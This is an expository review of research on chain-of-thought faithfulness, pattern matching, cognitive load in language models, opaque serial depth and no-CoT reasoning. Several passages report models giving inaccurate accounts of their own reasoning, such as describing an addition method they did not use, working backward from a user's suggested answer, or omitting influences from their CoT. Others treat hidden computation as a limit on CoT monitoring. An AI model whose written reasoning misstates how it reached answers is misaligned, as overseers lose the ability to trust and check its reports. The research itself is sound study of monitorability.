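Definitions of faithfulness vary. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) defines it as the extent to which the stated steps match the mechanism the model used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al.) also requires that the steps be logically sound, that the conclusion depend on them, and that they disclose all the relevant causes. Under the second definition, a chain of thought that contains an arithmetic mistake is unfaithful, even if the model really made that mistake and acted on it.

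Nwadike and colleagues call a CoT *valid* if its steps are correct and consistent, and *faithful* if it reflects what the model relied on. Their usage is more convenient because validity and faithfulness require different evidence. Anyone who can do arithmetic can check whether a chain of sums is valid. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 show that models can produce long valid arguments, but they don't show whether a given CoT produced a given answer.

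Deciding how much a faithful CoT has to mention is harder, since no readable text could list everything that happens in a forward pass. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often mistake an incomplete CoT for an unfaithful one. A common test adds a hint to the question and counts the CoT as unfaithful if the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. In their experiments with three small models, at least 80% of CoTs failed this test. They then generated many CoTs for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 CoTs about 90% of the time, while the other two did so less than 50% of the time. When the hint was hidden in formatting, generating more CoTs made little difference.

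Zaman and Srivastava think the improvement shows that the model had been leaving out the hint for brevity. That may be right, but one CoT out of 16 that mentions the hint doesn't help someone reading one of the other 15. It is more telling that even CoTs that didn't mention the hint carried part of its effect to the answer, which means a CoT can contribute to the answer and still leave out one of its causes.

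Bürger and colleagues found that necessary CoTs can omit things that influenced the answer. They had models diagnose difficult medical cases and compared how often a model was correct with and without a particular detail about the patient. If a model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, the detail must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers given with it, since (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that had a necessary CoT, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The CoTs almost never mentioned either influence. The method can't identify which individual answers were affected.

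Their explanation is that a model may need a CoT for only part of a problem. For example, it might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but could then account for the patient's age within a single forward pass.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the four questions to cases in which "genuine" could mean several things.

| Case | Steps carried out? | Necessary? | Load-bearing? | Faithful? |
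|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student recites a memorized proof | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| A mental calculator describes the school method but used another | Yes, but different ones | No | No | No |
| A model solves the chain of sums in one forward pass, then writes out the steps | Yes, unless it used a shortcut | No | Not if the answer was already settled | Only if the layers took the same steps |
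| A model works carefully through the chain, makes a slip and gets 38 | Yes, one of them wrongly | Depends on the model | Yes | Yes |

A student who recites a memorized proof isn't making the inferences in it, even if the proof is valid. Depending on how the student remembers the proof, they may need to start from the first line to reach the last, just as many people can't name the letter before Q without running through part of the alphabet. In that case, changing a line would throw the student off, but it wouldn't lead them to the conclusion that the changed line implies. The recitation is unfaithful if the student presents it as how they arrived at the result. Nwadike and colleagues note that memorization typically survives only small changes in wording, so an examiner could test for it by asking for the same proof with a different figure.

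Lindsey and colleagues found a real example of the mental calculator when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it got 95. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". A separate path worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

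That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the trace showed the model doing something else. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add by whatever method training produced. People can also report a method they didn't use. Psychologists have found second graders who said they had added and subtracted all the numbers in a problem, but who answered so fast that they must have used a shortcut.

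The model wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have been needed to produce it. The finding is good evidence against taking a model's later account of its method at face value, but a model that writes its working before answering might use it. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which a model did. Asked for a calculation involving the square root of 0.64, the model reached its answer through the square root of 64. But when the calculation involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't compute, and the user suggested an answer, it worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate value that would lead to it.

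*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) distinguishes reasoning from explaining, and the model that solves the chain of sums in one forward pass and then writes it out is explaining. It doesn't need the CoT to get the answer, but the CoT could still be an accurate description if the layers went through the same running values. If the layers instead tripled the 4 and added 24, the same text would be unfaithful. We can't tell which computation happened just from knowing that the answer came first.

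A careful chain of thought with one slip might end "10 + 8 = 19. 19 × 2 = 38." The answer is wrong, but the wrong line explains it, which is some evidence that the model was using the text. The chain may even be necessary for that answer, since a model that has to answer at once might almost never say 38. A *right* answer after a wrong line is more suspicious. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a word problem in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the impossible equation *y* = 2 × *y*, then later used the correct value of 140 for *y* without mentioning the change. The correct value had to come from somewhere other than the equation. The researchers excluded wrong final answers from their search for such cases, because mistaken reasoning is hard to distinguish from unfaithful reasoning when the answer is wrong.

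### Three things people call pattern matching

Critics often say that a model is "only pattern matching", as if this were the opposite of reasoning, but the phrase can mean at least three things.

Reasoning that isn't genuine can mean recalling an answer. *League of LLMs* (2025) reports that in 22 of 280 responses, models mistook a question for a well-known one with a similar form and applied what they had memorized. In one of these, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote an infinite series as a product, which works for some famous series but not for the one in the question. That example is closer to recalling a method than recalling an answer.

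Reasoning can also involve recalling a procedure. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced which training documents most influenced two models' outputs. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics problems, they usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results, but they often showed how to solve such a problem with a formula or code. A person doing long division also recalls a procedure, but still has to carry out the steps.

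Finally, it can mean following surface cues. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models genuine riddles and ordinary questions phrased like riddles. The models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the ordinary questions, and most of the models kept looking for a clever answer to the ordinary questions when a literal one was correct. The students who accepted invalid arguments because the terms matched may have been doing something similar.

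A model can skip reasoning steps by recalling an answer or using surface cues, but if it recalls a procedure, it still has to carry out the steps. Showing that a model relies on familiar patterns is therefore not enough to show that it skips the steps.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, complain that researchers seldom define pattern matching, and they define it as generalizing by swapping equivalent fragments of a problem. Two fragments are equivalent if swapping one for the other has never changed the result in the training data, across at least some minimum number of examples. Suppose a learner has seen that 4 + 5 and 2 + 7 lead to the same result whenever the same operation follows. If it has also seen that (2 + 7) × 3 = 27, it can answer 27 for (4 + 5) × 3 without having seen that problem. Pattern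 matching in this sense can't go beyond the problems that a series of swaps connects to the training data.

Chang and colleagues trained small models on invented two-step tasks with randomly chosen rules, so the models could not rely on arithmetic. On problems that swaps could not reach, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. On problems within reach, the successful models had developed similar internal activity for all fragments with the same intermediate value, which in the example above would be a shared representation of 9. By this definition, a model can carry out an intermediate step as part of matching patterns. They also list ways to generalize further, such as learning that the order of two inputs never matters, or reusing an operation in a new position.

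A model may also use different methods on different problems. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that the structure of the training data determines where a model falls on a spectrum between pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning. It also argues that models can work in exact steps on well-structured tasks and fall back on pattern recognition when the next step is ambiguous.

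People are an imperfect standard of comparison too. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday situations. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People often missed that the soup wasn't on the stove. They averaged 71% overall, and the models tended to do badly on the same kinds of question. When Studdiford and Lupyan interfered with the models' neurons, the resemblance to people depended mostly on neurons that responded to specific content, such as the kind of object involved, and less on those that tracked the abstract structure of the situation. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They could only look inside the models, so their conclusion about people is an inference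 from similar mistakes. The strongest models scored 87% and 90%, and their answers resembled people's less.

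## Which limits of a language model a load can reach

De Neys could make syllogisms harder by having students remember four dots, because people can hold little in mind. Language models can hold much more. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six models the memory tests that psychologists use on people. All six could repeat a list of 50 digits almost without error, while the average person manages about seven.

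The models also did well when they had to check a sum before each new item they memorized, scoring 92% to 99%, while people score about 53%. They had more trouble rearranging or updating what they had stored. When they had to repeat 15 digits backwards, the best model was right 83% of the time and the worst was never right, though hardly any people could do it. The models scored 67% to 85%, about the same as people, on the task Deck and colleagues used as a load, which is to spot a letter that matches the one three places back.

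These were small and medium-sized models from 2024, but the reason for their long memory applies to transformers generally. The digits stay in the prompt, so the model can access them on every forward pass. Giving a model more to store is therefore unlikely to work as a load the way it does for people. A load that acts on the model's layers, attention or written text is more likely to affect its reasoning.

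### Layers, attention and text

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can compute in one forward pass. A longer prompt adds token positions where the model can compute, but it doesn't add layers.

Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer gives each of those tokens a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with score *s* gets a weight of e^*s* divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the tokens. Suppose the one relevant token scores 5 and every irrelevant token scores 0. Since e^5 is about 148, the relevant token gets 148 / (148 + 100), or 60% of the weight, if there are 100 irrelevant tokens, and 1.5% if there are 10,000. Real models do much better than this because they have many sets of attention weights in each layer and can learn to separate the scores more sharply, but irrelevant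 text can still draw weight away from relevant text, especially if the two look alike.

De Langis and colleagues tested for this kind of competition with the flanker task, in which the subject responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores the others. For example, C might call for "yes" and B for "no". When the surrounding letters called for the wrong response, as in B B C B B, the models were right only 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 96% for people. The rows were very short, so text length wasn't the problem. The models may have been unable to ignore the other letters, or they may have been bad at finding the middle one by counting, since a counting error doesn't change the answer when all the letters call for the same response.

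The text a model writes helps with both limits. It lets the model start each step with all its layers available and copy out the one fact it needs from a long, distracting prompt. Of the three resources, this text is the easiest for an experimenter to take away, by limiting or banning it.

### Why a long chain needs written steps

A long list of operations can sometimes be completed in a few steps. The chain of sums from earlier has six operations, but they can be merged in pairs. "Add 5, multiply by 3" is the same as "triple and add 15", "subtract 7, divide by 2" is "halve and subtract 3.5", and "add 8, multiply by 2" is "double and add 16". A network could work out all three at the same time, merge the first two results, and then merge in the third to get "triple and add 24". That takes three rounds of merging and a final calculation. A chain of 1,000 operations would take about ten rounds,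 because each round halves the number of instructions left.

The relevant measure is therefore serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. A model that had learned to merge operations could get through a long chain with few layers, but theorists don't expect every problem to allow such merging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making one choice after another when the outcomes are partly random. If certain widely believed conjectures are true, no low-depth circuit of reasonable size can solve this problem in general. A model with few layers would then have to write something down or get some cases wrong.

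Chen, Peng and Wu proved a related result in 2024 without relying on such conjectures. Their problem is like looking up a name in one table, using the result to look something up in a second table, and so on. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, summarizes the theorem: a transformer with *L* layers can't solve a chain of *L* such steps if

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)),

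where *H* is the number of attention units in a layer, *d* is the size of each unit, *p* is the number of bits of precision and *n* is the length of the prompt. The left-hand side measures how much information a layer can pass along. With written steps, the problem becomes far easier.

However, the right-hand side grows extremely slowly with *n*. Kurtulush calculated that, for the theorem to apply to a real model with 28 layers, the prompt's length would have to be a number with more than 10^34 digits. The theorem therefore proves that there is a limit, but not that any existing prompt reaches it.

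To see whether the limit matters in practice, Kurtulush tested three fairly small models with and without a CoT:

| Model | School mathematics, no CoT | School mathematics, CoT | General knowledge, no CoT | General knowledge, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 84.4% |

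A CoT helped greatly with mathematics problems, which take two to eight dependent steps, and made little difference to questions that mostly require recalling a fact. Without a CoT, accuracy fell as the number of dependent steps rose, while with one it stayed roughly level, as expected if layers are the bottleneck. However, the no-CoT condition allowed 32 tokens for an answer, which is enough to write down several running values, so scores without any written steps could be lower.

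### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a measure of how much unseen step-by-step computation a model can do. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation the model can do without passing through an intermediate result that people can interpret. In an ordinary transformer, every written token counts as interpretable, so the opaque part is a single forward pass.

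To measure it, they break the network down into very simple operations and count the longest path through them. Multiplying two numbers adds 1 to the depth. Adding up *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds, since a network can add them in pairs. Their smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a constant and applies a simple function to the result, for a depth of 2.
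- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by constants (1), adds them up (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by constants (1) and adds them up (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. This is an upper bound, because another circuit might compute the same thing in fewer steps, and finding the shallowest one is usually intractable. The definition also limits the size of the circuit, because otherwise a giant table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a very shallow circuit for almost any task.

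For the Gemma 3 family of open models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. An automated calculation gave a bound of 4,096 for a design that uses only some of its parts for each token, and 11,268 for a Gemma model with a similar amount of active computation.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a more specific version in November. They count a token as interpretable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people understand, and if nobody has since retrained the model to use it as a code for something else. They also allow each step in the circuit to be any operation on two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

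*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the network, *S* is the length of the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and room for 32,768 tokens, so this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more careful count by Sheffield and colleagues came to 1,954.

That is less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. The figures differ because they are based on different rules for what counts as one step, so a depth means little except in comparison with others calculated the same way. Under the November rules, no open model that reasons in a CoT has a depth above 17,000. Depth has also grown slowly. If past trends continue, it will double every three to four years.

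A change of design could increase it much faster:

| Design | What the model does between written tokens | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Runs through its layers once | Grows with the number of layers, and slightly with the length of the text |
| Looped transformer | Runs through its layers several times | Multiplied by the number of loops, if it repeats all the layers |
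| Latent reasoning | Feeds its internal state back into the first layer instead of writing | Multiplied by the number of times it does this |
| Lasting memory of internal states | Stores states that people can't read and returns to them in later sessions | No fixed limit |

A thousand steps of latent reasoning would make a model a thousand times deeper. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

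Depth is only a rough guide to what a model can work out, so finding out how far a model gets requires testing it. About 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's unusually high depth comes from a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition, because the procedure couldn't carry out any sophisticated reasoning. A model with a depth in the thousands also can't necessarily take thousands of steps in an argument, because even one multiplication or one recalled fact may use several layers.

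### What models can do without a CoT

Estimating how long each question would take a person can put different tests on the same scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, Gould, Ward and colleagues estimated this horizon for models answering without a CoT, using 43 benchmarks and over 30,000 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across models, the horizon had been doubling every 373 days (95% interval: 167 to 691 days).

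In September, the same group tested GPT-6 Astra on most of the benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which made its horizon hard to estimate. The usual calculation gave 2.5 hours, with no upper limit on the uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The AI Security Institute's estimates, which cover only mathematics, are similar, with 30 minutes mentioned in the September report and a later figure of about 40 given by 凤凰网.

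One reader objected to the imaginary benchmarks because the researchers had no data showing that Astra would fail them. The researchers replied that the original calculation wasn't informative either, and that Astra already did badly on some much shorter tasks. It solved 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are similar but involve arithmetic. On the individual benchmarks that gave a usable estimate, its horizon ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours. So the "15 to 40 minutes" estimate doesn't mean that Astra can do any half-hour task without writing out its reasoning.

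The improvement over GPT-5.5 is much clearer than the horizon itself. Accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual patterns. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* had forecast that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the September estimate is roughly right, Astra was years early. (Such gains matter for oversight, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.)

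A model could also do well without a CoT because it has memorized the answers, which is a serious worry with public benchmarks. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 80% to 90% of the problems from several well-known competitions, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. A model working out the answers should do worse on harder problems. Greenblatt therefore put together a set of more obscure problems, on which accuracy did fall with difficulty.

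Subramani suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems. To check, Subramani made up new questions for *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026). Several of them ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave their name to the airport serving a certain city, and the questions describe that city more and more indirectly:

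| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra can't have memorized answers to questions that didn't exist, and its accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. A model might still take shortcuts, such as associating the Danube with Belgrade without considering which other capitals are on the river. The test was informal, with 20 or 50 attempts per question, but it makes memorization unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. Someone who knew the facts could answer any of these questions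 within two minutes.

It's not clear why Astra is so much better. If it does run through its layers more than once, it may be able to look up facts stored in the early layers a second time, which would help with this kind of question. Subramani leans towards this explanation. OpenAI reports that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a CoT, but so does getting better at predicting text. Better prediction could raise no-CoT accuracy without any change in depth.

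### More computation without more steps

Filler tokens add computation without adding written steps, so they offer a way to tell which of the two a model lacks. Earlier studies found that they didn't help models released before 2024, but in Greenblatt's December 2025 results, a count from 1 to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%, far more than chance would explain. Nonsense Latin and stating the problem five times worked equally well.

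Many other models gained little or nothing. GPT-4.1 went from 20.2% to 20.8% with the same filler. Filler lowered the arithmetic score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%. Astra gained up to 12 percentage points on competition mathematics in the September tests, but lost up to 14 on a set of questions about strategic scheming. So whether filler helps depends on both the model and the task.

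Opus 4.5 plausibly used the extra tokens to calculate, but the prompt also told the model that the filler was meant to give it extra space to process the problem, and this wording alone may have had some effect. The gain when the problem appeared several times doesn't fully settle whether the model was calculating, since repetition might make the problem easier to read.

Filler hardly changes a model's serial depth. In the formula from Sheffield and colleagues, doubling the length of the text adds only 1 to that depth per layer. The six extra points are therefore best read as a measure of what Opus 4.5 can do with more parallel computation, and they don't show that it does hidden work behind an ordinary CoT. Writing out its reasoning raised the same model's score to 90.6%, a gain about eight times as large as the one from filler.

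### Whether a CoT can act as an executive

De Langis and colleagues asked whether a chain of thought could do for a language model what the central executive does for a person. They compared models that reason in writing with similar models that don't.

On the flanker task, when the surrounding letters corresponded to the wrong response, a chain of thought raised accuracy from 47% to 91% in a Llama model and from 64% to 98.5% in a Qwen model. However, the models often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens on a task that takes people less than half a second, and they wrote as much when all the letters agreed as when they conflicted.

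A CoT was less useful on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and works out the right rule from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect". The rule sometimes changes without warning. Healthy adults are right about 77% of the time. The ordinary Llama model scored 31% with the instructions that people get, and its reasoning counterpart scored 14%. A reasoning Qwen model scored 47%, against 30% for an older one without reasoning. People's most common mistake is to stick to the old rule after it has changed. The models seldom made that mistake, because they hadn't settled on a rule.

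Their CoTs suggest one reason. Some ran past 30,000 tokens, and some described cards that didn't exist. One model had just been told that its answer was correct, but its CoT still considered whether the rule had changed, although the instructions said to keep using a rule that worked. A CoT didn't consistently help on the memory tests either. Evidently a model needs both space to write and the ability to use it well. These models had learned to write CoTs for mathematics and similar problems, so other training might produce better executive control. The comparison is also imperfect because the reasoning Llama model differed from the ordinary one in its training as well as in having a CoT.

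### Where the comparison with people breaks down

De Neys's students saw the dots for less than a second and then had to keep them in mind. If the grid had stayed on the screen, there would have been no memory load. A model that has to remember *lamp, river, coat* is like a student who can still see the grid, because it can reread its whole context. If the three words make its arithmetic worse, they probably compete for attention or change what the model writes. The drop in accuracy wouldn't show that the model had run out of storage.

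The other difference is that a model's text is both its memory and its output. Telling a person to keep an answer short doesn't take away their working memory, but the same instruction can leave a model with nowhere to put its running total. A second task can have this effect even without a length limit, if it leads the model to write out fewer steps. But an experimenter can read the model's memory, cut it off halfway or change a 27 to a 28, which nobody could do with the students' working memory.

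## Adding a second task or distracting material

De Neys loaded students' memory by showing them four dots. An experimenter has to write a language model's second task into the prompt, which also makes the prompt longer and messier. If the model then gets more problems wrong, either the second task or the extra text could be responsible. An experimenter can tell which by adding a condition in which the model sees the same material but doesn't have to act on it, though few experiments include one.

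### Sums mixed into sentences

Someone who hears "The cocktail blended the bartender" may well take it to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail, since that makes more sense. Psycholinguists call this rational inference and have found that people do it more under cognitive load. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Rei Emura and Saku Sugawara tested whether language models also do it more under load.

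They gave sentences to seven models from 2024 and 2025 and asked a yes-or-no question about each one, such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" There were three conditions:

- **Single task:** The model reads the plain sentence and answers the question.
- **Noisy single task:** Pieces of sums alternate with the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The prompt tells the model to ignore them.
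- **Dual task:** The text has the same sums in it, but the model has to write down their answers before it answers the question.

The sums ranged from adding two one-digit numbers to adding three 30-digit numbers. The noisy and dual conditions used the same mixture of words and sums, so the length and messiness of the sentence can't explain a difference between the two conditions.

Emura and Sugawara wanted to know whether the second task hurt implausible sentences more than plausible ones. For each item and condition, they calculated

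Δ = accuracy on the plausible version − accuracy on the implausible version,

and then compared the conditions:

*D* = Δ(dual) − Δ(noisy).

This is called a difference in differences. If solving the sums lowered accuracy equally on both kinds of sentence, Δ would stay the same and *D* would be zero. A positive *D* means that the model relied more on plausibility when it had to solve the sums. They made the same comparison with the single task instead of the noisy one.

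The models fell into two groups. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini did worse on implausible sentences in the dual task than in the other two conditions, for four of the six sentence constructions, though o3-mini and o4-mini stayed near 100% throughout. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse whenever the sentence contained sums, whether or not they had to solve them. Without the noisy condition, the drop in these four models would have looked like an effect of the second task, when the presence of the sums was enough to cause it.

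The division between the groups is not clear-cut. When the correct answer was "yes", as it would be for "Did the cocktail blend the bartender?", the plausibility gap was larger in the dual task for all seven models. Emura and Sugawara also could not explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fell into different groups.

The first group's errors suggest that these models relied on the order of the main words and neglected the small words "to", "was" and "by". They often failed on sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", and GPT-4o also failed on passives like "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Without the small words, these become "chef send friend gift" and "bartender blend cocktail", which sound fine. The models made the most errors of this kind when the sums had 30-digit numbers.

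For comparison, Emura and Sugawara gave the easiest sums to 33 people. They applied the same accuracy requirements as for the models, which left data from only 14.

| Sentences | Single task | Noisy single task | Dual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |
| Gap before rounding | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 6.4 points |

*D* was therefore about 2.9 points for people. The pattern resembles GPT-4o's, but the sample was too small for a significance test. Most of the decline was also general, since people lost 13 points even on plausible sentences.

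The noisy condition rules out many other explanations, but the dual task differed from it in more than the need to solve sums. The dual-task prompt told the models to prioritize the sums over the question, so they may have answered the question less carefully for that reason. They also had to write a list of numbers just before answering. Emura and Sugawara then dropped every trial with a wrong sum. This was a sensible way to make sure the models did the second task, but it means the dual-task results come from a selected set of trials.

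Longer text doesn't seem to have the same effect. In an earlier study that Emura and Sugawara cite, models were less accurate on longer sentences, whether plausible or implausible, but didn't rely more on plausibility.

### Counting while doing something else

A model can often limit the effect of a load by writing things down. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) used a main task where writing helps less. The prompt contains a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and the model has to count them. A note such as "40 so far" is hard to use because nothing marks the fortieth letter, whereas a model that has written 27 in the chain of sums can find the next operation and continue.

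They tested each model at one length after another and defined its counting capacity as the length where its answers went from mostly right to mostly wrong. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The drop in accuracy was usually abrupt. Claude Fable 5, for example, gave the exact count at nearly every length up to 317 and then failed within a narrow range. Capacity also depended on the symbols. One leading model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

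Dai and Fan compared 77 models with written reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. Some models' capacity rose or fell a lot.

Reasoning helped far more with tracking four objects through a series of swaps than with counting. It raised tracking capacity in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, while counting capacity in the same 13 models rose by a factor of only 1.07. In the swapping task, a model can write down where each object is after a given swap and find that swap again in the prompt. A chain of thought evidently works well as memory when the model can connect what it wrote to a place in the problem.

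Dai and Fan then tested whether a second task would lower counting capacity. They put the second task before the row of letters, and the model had to answer both. In one version, the model followed a pointer chain, in which each entry leads to the next. In others, it applied a rule to a row or grid of digits and worked out how many digits of a certain kind the result would contain. They set the size of the row and grid tasks to 60% of what the model could handle with no other task.

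The two controls were a grid of similar length with the answer printed in the prompt, and an encyclopedia passage with an easy question about it. The table gives the average counting capacity over five runs, also expressed as a percentage of the capacity for counting alone.

| What came before the letters | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 357 | 95 |
| Control: grid with the answer printed | 324 (91%) | 88 (93%) |
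| Control: passage with an easy question | 367 (103%) | 85 (90%) |
| Pointer chain | 332 (93%) | 63 (67%) |
| Rule for a row | 387 (108%) | 87 (92%) |
| Rule for a grid | 291 (81%) | 84 (89%) |

The clearest effect was on Claude Sonnet 5 when it had to follow the pointer chain. It followed the chain correctly every time, but its counting capacity was between 62 and 64 in all five runs, well below its capacity with the printed answer (*p* = 0.001). Dai and Fan had originally included the pointer chain as a control. They had reason to expect that it would not affect counting, because a model with nothing else to do can follow a very long chain by writing down where it is.

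The grid's effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash is less certain. Capacity with the grid was lower than for counting alone (*p* = 0.03), but not reliably lower than with the printed answer (*p* = 0.24). Dai and Fan report that one load in each model lowered counting more than the controls did, but only the result for Claude Sonnet 5 is statistically reliable.

Claude Sonnet 5's result for the grid shows why an experimenter has to score both tasks. The model counted no worse than in the controls, but it got only 65% of the grids right, although they were well within the size it could handle when the grid was its only task. Scoring only the counting would have missed this effect.

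Dai and Fan first ran each condition once, and the rule for a row appeared to cut capacity to 64% in Gemini 3.7 Flash and 72% in Claude Sonnet 5. Over five runs, the averages were 108% and 92%. Two runs of the same model under the same conditions can differ by 20% to 30%, so a single run could easily have produced a false finding.

They also tried the experiment on three open models. It didn't work as a test of second tasks, because the models almost never solved the rows and grids and so may not have been doing the second task at all. But for two of the models, ordinary text before the letters was enough to disturb the count. Qwen3.6-35B's counting capacity fell to 56% of normal with one control text and 52% with the other, and Gemma 4 26B's fell to 78% with the encyclopedia passage. These models answered the easy control questions correctly.

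### One problem in several presentations

Gupta and colleagues studied a wider range of prompt changes. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, includes analogies as well as the word problems and chains described earlier. An analogy prompt might pair "nevada : ho" with "las vegas : !ho", and the model has to infer the rule, which is to add an exclamation mark, and apply it to a new pair. The prompt usually contains several problems of the same type, but the model has to answer only one, writing a brief explanation first.

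They tested five fairly small open models on 200 problems of each type per experiment. Besides adding a second task, they varied the number of other problems, how much these resembled the target, the order of the steps, and whether the model had to infer something the text normally stated. The table gives average accuracy before and after each change.

| Change | Word problems | Chains | Analogies |
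|---|---|---|---|
| From no other problems to 49 (19 for analogies) | 89.3% → 75.3% | 93.3% → 78.6% | 75.5% → 38.3% |
| From dissimilar to similar other problems | 87.8% → 79.7% | 93.8% → 97.8% | 52.3% → 21.0% |
| Steps shuffled within each problem | 89.5% → 76.3% | 97.9% → 95.4% | 49.7% → 29.0% |
| Steps shuffled across all the problems | 89.5% → 55.1% | 97.9% → 83.7% | 49.7% → 18.5% |
| Something stated becomes something to infer | 88.9% → 81.0% | 91.3% → 54.4% | 48.6% → 37.3% |

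Extra problems hurt performance most on analogies, where each one offers another rule that the model might apply by mistake. Similar distractors slightly improved performance on the chains, where the names in the question identify the right chain, so the model can't easily confuse it with another.

Shuffling caused large losses even though it adds no text. It only reorders the sentences, which keep labels such as [1.3] giving the problem and step numbers. In Gupta and colleagues' example word problem, each change either adds to the total or subtracts from it, so the answer is the same in any order. A model still has to find the right four or five statements among those of the other problems. Shuffling lowered accuracy on word problems by 34 points, far more than including 49 other problems in order did.

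Some of these changes arguably affect more than presentation. In the last row, a chain might say "the latter" in place of a name. The answer is the same, but the model has to take an extra step to work out what "the latter" refers to. Reassembling a shuffled problem is extra work too. So these results show that models are sensitive to how a problem is laid out, but not that the reasoning stayed equally difficult.

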